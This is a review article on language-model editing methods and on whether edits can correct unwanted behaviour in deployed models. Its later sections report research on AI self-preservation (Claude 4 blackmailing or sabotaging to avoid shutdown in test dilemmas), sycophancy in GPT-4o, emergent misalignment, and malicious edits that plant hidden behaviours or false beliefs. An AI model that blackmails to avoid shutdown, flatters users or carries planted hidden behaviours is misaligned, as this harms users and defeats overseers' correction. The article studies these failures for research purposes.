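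Mitchell described a second kind of notebook, ConCoRD, which lists what the model has said before (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022, *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*). One question-answering model said that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, but denied that a sparrow has feet. ConCoRD collects several candidate answers to each question in a group. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, compares the candidates. A solver then picks the combination that fits together best.

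Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model asked for the capital of Afghanistan gives "Tbilisi" probability 0.6 and "Kabul" 0.4, and asked for the capital of Georgia gives "Tbilisi" 0.9. The score for a pair of answers is the product of their odds, $p/(1-p)$, multiplied by 0.1 if a contradiction is detected with probability 0.9. Answering "Tbilisi" to both questions scores $1.5 \times 9 \times 0.1 = 1.35$. Answering "Kabul" and then "Tbilisi" scores $0.67 \times 9 \approx 6$, so that pair is selected.

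On yes-or-no questions about everyday facts, ConCoRD raised the Macaw-Large model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that is useful when one answer is much more common than the other) from 0.83 to 0.91. It is much less effective for editing. When Mitchell and colleagues supplied a true sentence relevant to each question, a T5-Large model's F1 rose only from 0.314 to 0.328. ConCoRD can only choose among answers that the base model already proposes, and always choosing the best one would have raised F1 only to 0.393.

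### Tests of what an edit implies

If Rishi Sunak becomes prime minister, the name of the prime minister's wife changes too. Mitchell said in the interview that MEND handles such consequences poorly and that SERAC handles them only to some extent. Two groups built tests for handling these consequences in 2023.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a set of about 5,000 edits with six kinds of questions. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Prince should also become that brother's sibling. The model should name the new brother's profession, and it should name him as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. The edit should also hold for the name "Prince Roger Nelson". Prince's existing sister should remain his sister, and his mother should not change. Cohen and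 colleagues counted only edits that had taken hold and questions that the model could answer beforehand, so wrong answers are not due to missing knowledge.

On GPT-2 XL, MEND got 39% of the logical consequences right, and ROME got 27%. On the two kinds of questions that combine the edit with another fact, MEND scored 17% and 14%, while ROME scored 38% on both.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested longer chains of two to four facts. In one example, the edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, so the employer of WALL-E's creator should now have its headquarters in Beijing. Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of such questions correctly. After MEMIT's edits, it could recall 96% of the new facts but answered only 7% of the chained questions correctly; after MEND's, the figures were 73% and 8%. Prompting the model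 to reason step by step raised both scores on chained questions to about 12%.

MEND did better on real changes, mostly new office-holders. With step-by-step reasoning it scored 38%, close to the 47% before editing, while MEMIT scored 5%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that MEND may be especially good at editing relations such as "head of state".

### Letting the base model read the correction

The retrieve-and-prompt baseline in the SERAC tests used SERAC's classifier to find the right correction, then gave that correction to the base model instead of the counterfactual model. It scored 0.49 on plain questions. Since the classifier was the same, the low score was due to the base model, a T5 trained to answer from memory. Within a year, the same approach worked better with stronger base models.

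Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". This beat ROME by an average of 29 points on LLaMA-7B, and GPT-3 scored between 78% and 90% on the three parts of RippleEdits. The experimenters supplied the right fact each time, so these scores measure how well a model uses a correction, not how well a system finds it.

Zhong and colleagues' method, MeLLo, includes the search. It stores edits in a memory, as SERAC does, but uses neither of SERAC's trained models. The base model splits a question into steps and gives a tentative answer to each. A retriever fetches the closest stored edit, and the base model checks whether that edit contradicts the tentative answer. Each step can use a different edit, so MeLLo can apply several edits to one question, while SERAC can apply only one. The table shows percent accuracy on the real-world changes as the number of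 edited cases grows.

| Edited cases | 1 | 100 | 500 | 1,868 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND on GPT-J | 38.2 | 17.4 | 12.7 | 4.6 |
| MeLLo on GPT-J | 85.9 | 45.7 | 33.8 | 30.7 |
| MeLLo on GPT-3.5 | 91.1 | 87.4 | 86.2 | 85.5 |

Corrections stored outside the model can therefore also become less reliable as they accumulate, at least when a weak model uses them. Even GPT-3.5's accuracy on the invented edits fell from 52% to 31% as the number of cases grew to 3,000. *DeepEdit* (2024) showed that edits from different cases in the original test contradicted one another, which made 998 of the 3,000 reference answers wrong. Zhong and colleagues corrected the test set in September 2024, and the figures here come from the corrected paper.

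More recent comparisons also favour retrieval. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) tested five language models over eight rounds of updates and found that retrieval was nearly three times as accurate on the edited facts as editing methods, though slower to answer. Ordinary fine-tuning of a small set of added weights also beat the specialised editors. By 2026, putting corrections in the prompt was a standard baseline. In *Cortex* (2026), the prompt instructs GPT-OSS and Qwen2.5 models to prioritise a list of "Updated Facts" over anything they learned before, and tells Qwen3 models that they are observers from a parallel timeline.

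Models still sometimes reject a correction placed in their prompt. *CRANE* (2026) tested this in models that reason about images. Vision-R1 answered 57.2% of rephrased-image questions correctly in ordinary cases, but only 10.8% when the picture contradicted the edit. In its written reasoning, it typically described the picture, noted the conflict and then dismissed the new fact. None of these comparisons includes a 2026 frontier model, so it is unclear how often the strongest current systems do this.

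Researchers who edit weights have other objections. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026) says that such methods depend on good retrieval, are limited by prompt length and add delay. It also excludes them from parameter editing because they leave the parameters unchanged. That is reasonable for a paper about weights, but a developer who only needs correct answers has little reason to rule out a method on that ground.

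### Training MEND's editor on implications

MEND's failure on implications may come from its training, which rewards correct answers only to rephrasings of the edit. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, kept the editor network and changed what it learns. The edit is now a plain sentence, such as "Keir Starmer was elected prime minister of the UK", and the training loss covers $P$ questions about its consequences:

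$$L_e = -\frac{1}{P} \sum_{i=1}^{P} \log p_{\tilde W}(a_i \mid q_i).$$

One of these questions might ask for the prime minister's year of birth. PropMEND also edits lower layers than MEND does.

Liu and colleagues found that in nearly a third of the RippleEdits questions they tested, the answer appears word for word in the edit, so a model can succeed by copying. On questions that require more than copying, a Llama model with a billion weights scored 9.2% before editing, 8.2% after MEND and 22.4% after PropMEND. Putting the fact in the prompt instead also gave 22.4%.

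Many of those questions involve obscure people a small model has learned nothing about, so Liu and colleagues built a second test around well-known countries, companies and species. Each edit describes an invented person or company, and each question combines that description with a familiar fact, such as the currency of the country where the person was born. The scores are percentages for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights.

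| | Familiar from editor training | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| MEND | 12.3 | 9.9 | 11.1 | 10.9 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| Fact in the prompt | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |

In a smaller version of PropMEND, training on rephrasings again instead of consequence questions cut the first score from 56.7% to 10.6%. This is strong evidence that MEND's training objective was the problem. But the new objective mostly helps with the kinds of consequence included in training. With more training data and an editor of 3.4 billion weights, over twice the size of the model being edited, the first column rose to 98.5% while the last stayed at 17.8%. Liu and colleagues tested only single edits, so PropMEND may also collapse over long sequences of edits, as MEND does.

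### When the right scope is undetermined

All these tests assume that someone knows what should follow from an edit, but Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often nobody does. They treat editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational person should change their beliefs when they learn something new, and list twelve open problems.

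Suppose a developer edits a model to say that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. The edit doesn't specify whether both are American, Canadian, or from somewhere else. More ordinary edits can be ambiguous too. If the UK prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the model has no clear new address to give. An edit's implications also depend on the model's other beliefs, as in Mitchell's question about Johnson and Eton. SERAC's classifier can learn from training examples which answers the developer wants to change, but someone still has to choose those examples.

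To get a test with definite answers, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world. They generated 204 million tokens of simple statements about people and things, in which some properties make others more likely. Where someone studied, for example, affects their probable occupation. They trained a language model with 83 million weights on this text and fitted a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities by the rules of probability theory, to the same data. For a subject $s$, it calculates the probability of an occupation $o_d$ by summing over the possible places of study $o_u$:

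$$p(o_d \mid s) = \sum_{o_u} p(o_d \mid o_u)\, p(o_u \mid s).$$

Correcting the university someone attended changes the last factor, and the formula gives the exact new probability of each occupation. For example, an edit to where Grace Stone Coates studied should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the language model learned the new university and kept the old occupation. Across all the edits that should have changed the most likely occupation, the model always gave the edited university correctly but gave the correct new occupation 1% of the time.

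That result is less general than it sounds, because the model was tiny and the only editing method tested was a restricted form of fine-tuning, not MEND or SERAC. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better, but their explanation would apply to large models too. Training on a fixed body of text never requires a model to revise what it has learned, so a few more steps of the same training may not produce sensible revisions.

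In 2023, Pinter and Elhadad went further, arguing that language models are too unreliable to serve as editable stores of knowledge. They recommended alternatives such as updating the documents that a model retrieves. Hase and colleagues reply that developers need control over individual beliefs in a model, so the problem has to be solved. Retrieval also doesn't avoid the main difficulty they raise, because a stored note about Obama and Trudeau leaves the two men's nationality as uncertain as a change to the weights does.

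Hase and colleagues also object that edit requests come without a source or supporting evidence. A model should accept a correction from its developer, but it may do better to doubt one from a stranger. The picture tests in *CRANE* count every rejected edit as a failure, but a model given a photograph that contradicts an unsupported sentence may have good reason to rely on the photograph.

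## Whether edits can correct unwanted behaviour in deployed models

Mitchell hoped that editing would change how models behave as well as the facts they have learned. The ethics statement in the MEND paper describes editing as one of several tools maintainers could use to change undesirable behaviours as they discover them. The paper also suggests using MEND to reduce a model's toxic output once someone has observed it, but reports no experiments on this.

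In his February 2023 interview with Stanford HAI, Mitchell said that models should keep up with the values of the people they serve, and that editing might achieve this more cheaply than training a new model whenever those values change. He gave the example of a public chatbot that was consistently negative about vaccines. He said that making it a little more positive on that one topic would be useful, but less clear-cut than correcting a fact.

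Someone has to notice a fault before an edit can correct it. Mitchell said that the maintainers usually decide what to change, or people sort through reports from users. His group was considering how to train a model to detect new information that conflicts with what it has already learned. This might detect a change of prime minister, but it would probably miss a chatbot's habit of flattering its users, because news stories wouldn't contradict that behaviour.

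Other writers have tied editing more closely to alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Sam Marks's *Turning off lights with model editing* (2023) describes researchers who could not get an image generator to draw a bedroom with its lamps off, however they worded the request. In another generator, they found a neuron that seemed to control the brightness of the lamps and turned it down. Marks offers this as a toy template for alignment. Wang and Veitch (2024), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that the best edits at randomly chosen places in a model can work as well as aligning the whole model. An edit that works is therefore little evidence that the developer has found where the behaviour comes from.

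### Changing a chatbot's opinion

The SERAC paper contains Mitchell's most direct test of editing behaviour. Here the edit descriptor names a topic and a sentiment, such as "vaccines" and "positive", and gives no model answer. Mitchell and colleagues collected 15,989 topics and had a chatbot with 3 billion weights write ten positive and ten negative replies about each. They then edited BlenderBot-90M, a chatbot with 90 million weights, and scored each edit by

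$$\mathrm{ES} = \sigma(l_e^+ - l_e^-)\cdot \min\bigl(1,\; e^{\,l_e^+ - l_{base}^+}\bigr).$$

Here $l_e^+$ is the average log-probability per token that the edited model gives to ready-made replies with the wanted sentiment, $l_e^-$ is the same average for replies with the unwanted sentiment, and $l_{base}^+$ is the unedited model's average for the wanted replies. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The first factor is high if the edited model gives the wanted replies a higher probability than the unwanted ones. The second falls if the edit has made sensible replies on the topic less probable. A model that gives both sentiments the same average, with no loss of fluency, scores 0.5.

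SERAC scored 0.991 with zero drawdown. MEND scored 0.494 with a drawdown of 2.149, so it disturbed the chatbot's other conversations without shifting the opinions it expressed. Putting the instruction in the base model's prompt gave 0.506, which suggests that the instruction had little effect on this small chatbot. SERAC's zero drawdown came from an easy test, because the other prompts were unrelated to the edit. For an edit about singing in the shower, one of them was about the end of *Game of Thrones*. The test did not measure whether an edit about vaccines also changed what the chatbot said about antibiotics.

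The vaccine edit worked on a topic that was not in SERAC's training data. The chatbot's replies were nearly all hostile before the edit and consistently favourable afterwards, but they were not better informed. One edited reply was "they're great! i don't know if i've ever had one", and in another the chatbot called vaccines a good thing and then added that it didn't agree with them. For public health information, a developer would want the facts corrected too.

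### Feedback that spreads too far

Users' complaints about behaviour often come with a condition, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." The model should keep using emojis elsewhere. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, a paper that Mitchell co-wrote, found that existing methods tended to apply such feedback where it did not belong. Their own method, C3PO (Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization), turns one sentence of feedback into a small training set:

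1. GPT-4 lists kinds of request that the feedback might concern. For each kind it writes some requests that the feedback covers and some near misses. If the feedback asks for bare code in reply to Python coding questions, "How can I implement backprop in Python?" is covered and "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" is a near miss.
2. The model answers all of these, along with a fixed set of unrelated requests.
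3. The model revises its answers to the covered requests in line with the feedback.
4. Fine-tuning teaches the model to prefer the revised answers on covered requests and to keep its original answers on everything else.

The training loss is

$$L = L_{DPO}(\text{covered}) + \lambda_1 L_{SFT}(\text{unrelated}) + \lambda_2 L_{SFT}(\text{near misses}).$$

The last two terms are small when the model still finds its original answers probable, and the constants $\lambda$ set how much they count. The first term is the loss from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). For a request $x$ with revised answer $y^+$ and original answer $y^-$, it is

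$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\pi_\theta$ the model being trained. The loss falls as the revised answer gains more probability, relative to where it started, than the original answer does. MEND's training had no such near misses.

Stephan and colleagues tested 100 pieces of feedback on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion weights. In the table, adherence measures how much better the changed model follows the feedback than the original model does where the feedback applies. Its maximum is 1. Spread is the average size of the change where the feedback does not apply, and should be 0.

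| Method | Adherence | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about relevance first | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers and unchanged ones | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| DPO without the penalties | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

The prompt told the model to use the feedback only where it was relevant, but the feedback still affected other answers. Compared with prompting, C3PO lowered adherence by about 0.11 and reduced the spread to other answers by 0.35. Prompts have a clear advantage over weight changes for facts, but they did not have it for conditional rules of behaviour on this model. A 2026 frontier model would probably handle such a rule better.

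GPT-4 both wrote the near misses and graded 86 of the 100 pieces of feedback, so a low spread partly reflects agreement with GPT-4 about where the feedback applies. C3PO also needs a new training run for each piece of feedback, with 960 near misses and 960 unrelated requests, which makes it much slower than one step of MEND. The results for combining edits are encouraging but come from only ten pairs. When Stephan and colleagues added together the weight changes for two pieces of feedback, the model followed both almost as well as it had followed each alone. They did not test larger combinations.

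### When the fault is a disposition

A rule about emojis applies to a defined set of inputs, but a tendency to deceive or flatter can appear in any conversation, so nobody can list the inputs whose answers should change. Michael Ripa makes a related objection in *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* (2023). Suppose a developer overwrites every fact a chatbot knows about poisonous mushrooms to stop it from helping people find them. The edit would not remove any harmful goals the chatbot had, so it could still exaggerate the benefits of eating wild fungi, or a user could restore the missing facts by pasting in a document. Ripa concludes that editing would have to change goals and decisions to be useful for alignment.

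Some researchers have tried to reduce harmful output with edits. *Adaptive Detoxification* (2025) proposes toxicity-aware edits meant to preserve a model's general abilities. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) examines how robust such edits are and still describes reliable safety as an open challenge. Editing can also weaken a model's existing safety training. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) reports that with most editing methods, even dozens of edits could make an aligned model less safe.

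A single edit can worsen a model's behaviour on subjects the edit didn't address. In *Position*, a paper on the safety risks of editing, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe experiments in which editing one biased sentence into Llama 3 increased the model's bias in most other categories. In another experiment, editing in an unethical response on one topic led to more unethical responses on others.

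Ordinary fine-tuning can have the same effect on a larger scale. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on insecure computer code, and it began to give harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a way to train a model on narrow bad data without the broad damage. They trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using several schedules for the size of the training steps. In most of their experiments, the better a model had learned the narrow data, the worse it behaved in general, and no schedule gave a meaningfully better trade-off.

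Some of the damage may come from further training itself. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers from a chemistry forum, even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted ones caused more. The harm also varied from one question to another, and they could predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores from a model's internal state before the narrow training. That is useful, but far from enough for a developer to predict how far an edit will spread.

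These experiments trained models on whole datasets, without the penalties that MEND and C3PO place on changes to other behaviour, so they are not edits in Mitchell's sense. A useful next experiment would test whether C3PO's penalties can contain emergent misalignment. The single-edit results that Youssef and colleagues describe are more direct evidence, and they suggest that the problem does not depend on large amounts of data.

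Training a model to behave well in some situations can do little to improve its behaviour in others. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that Claude 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas, in one case threatening to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

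Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of repair risky because it removes a visible symptom that could help detect the underlying fault.

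A different dataset did better. In it, a user facing a dilemma asks Claude for advice, and Claude gives a thoughtful answer. With 3 million tokens, about 1/28 as much text, this dataset matched the best result on the original test and also improved the score on a wider audit.

Kutasov and colleagues did not test any model editor, but if 10,000 examples of good conduct barely changed how Claude behaved in similar dilemmas, a single corrected answer is unlikely to change its character. An edit that fixes only the reported case would hide the problem in the same way. Kutasov and colleagues do consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training).

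### How firmly a model holds an edited belief

Even a well-defined correction may not last if users argue with the model. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* by implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers checked whether the model used that temperature in code for a smart oven and whether it defended the figure against a second model over four turns of debate.

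They compared three ways of implanting a false fact: a persuasive prompt, the weight editor AlphaEdit, and synthetic document fine-tuning. For the last, they trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if the fact were true.

| | Used in related tasks | Held under challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Usually | Often abandoned |
| AlphaEdit | Rarely | No |
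| Synthetic documents | Usually | Usually, except for the most absurd facts |

The document-trained models kept most of their false beliefs even when told that their training had included something false and that they should answer from first principles. The beliefs were not always consistent. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

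AlphaEdit's failure is evidence against weight editing, but the test was harder than the task AlphaEdit was built for. Each false fact came with a story several paragraphs long, which the experimenters had to split into single-sentence edits, so AlphaEdit had to make many edits that were consistent with one another. Slocum and colleagues did not test MEND or SERAC. The result for prompts matters for systems that retrieve corrections and show them to the base model, because a persistent user might persuade such a model to abandon a correction.

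Training on documents lacks much of what made editing attractive. It takes tens of thousands of texts per fact, and the developer has to mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages to keep the model from mentioning the new fact in unrelated conversations. Slocum and colleagues also point out that they implanted isolated facts, while many safety applications would need to instil values.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. In one experiment this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the documents were not written around the test scenarios. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. The training was meant to change behaviour broadly, which a model editor has to avoid.

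### Who gets to make the edits

Mitchell and his co-authors warned about misuse in both of their main papers. In the MEND ethics statement, they wrote that effective editors could let the maintainers of a deployed model build hidden behaviours into it. The SERAC paper gives the example of an oppressive government that requires companies to edit their chatbots to produce propaganda on chosen topics. Mitchell and his colleagues add that an adversary could apply the same SERAC editor to newly released open models with almost no extra work, because it works with many base models.

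Youssef and colleagues argue that this danger has received too little attention. Editing tools are free and need little computing power, and an edited model can otherwise look normal. Websites that host models let anyone upload a modified copy and don't check what has changed. They call for models that resist tampering and for ways to detect and reverse malicious edits.

Part of the case that people could use editing to plant falsehoods rests on success rates of nearly 100% in the usual editing tests. More realistic tests have since found much lower rates. This weakens the argument less than one might expect, because someone planting a falsehood may need to change only one answer, while a maintainer needs edits that cover every phrasing and survive months of further corrections.

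### How companies repair deployed models

In 2025 OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company went back to an earlier version. Rolling back avoids having to decide which inputs an edit should affect, but it works only if an earlier version without the fault exists, and it also removes any improvements the update made.

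Another way to correct unwanted behaviour is to add standing instructions to the prompt that a deployed model receives with every request. They take effect at once and are easy to remove, but they don't change the weights, so the model may still tend to behave the same way wherever the instructions are absent.

Anthropic responded to the blackmail results by changing how it trains its models, and it has begun to automate this kind of repair. *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that devise further training to fix ten alignment failures. Anthropic calls the results early positive signals, but it did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.
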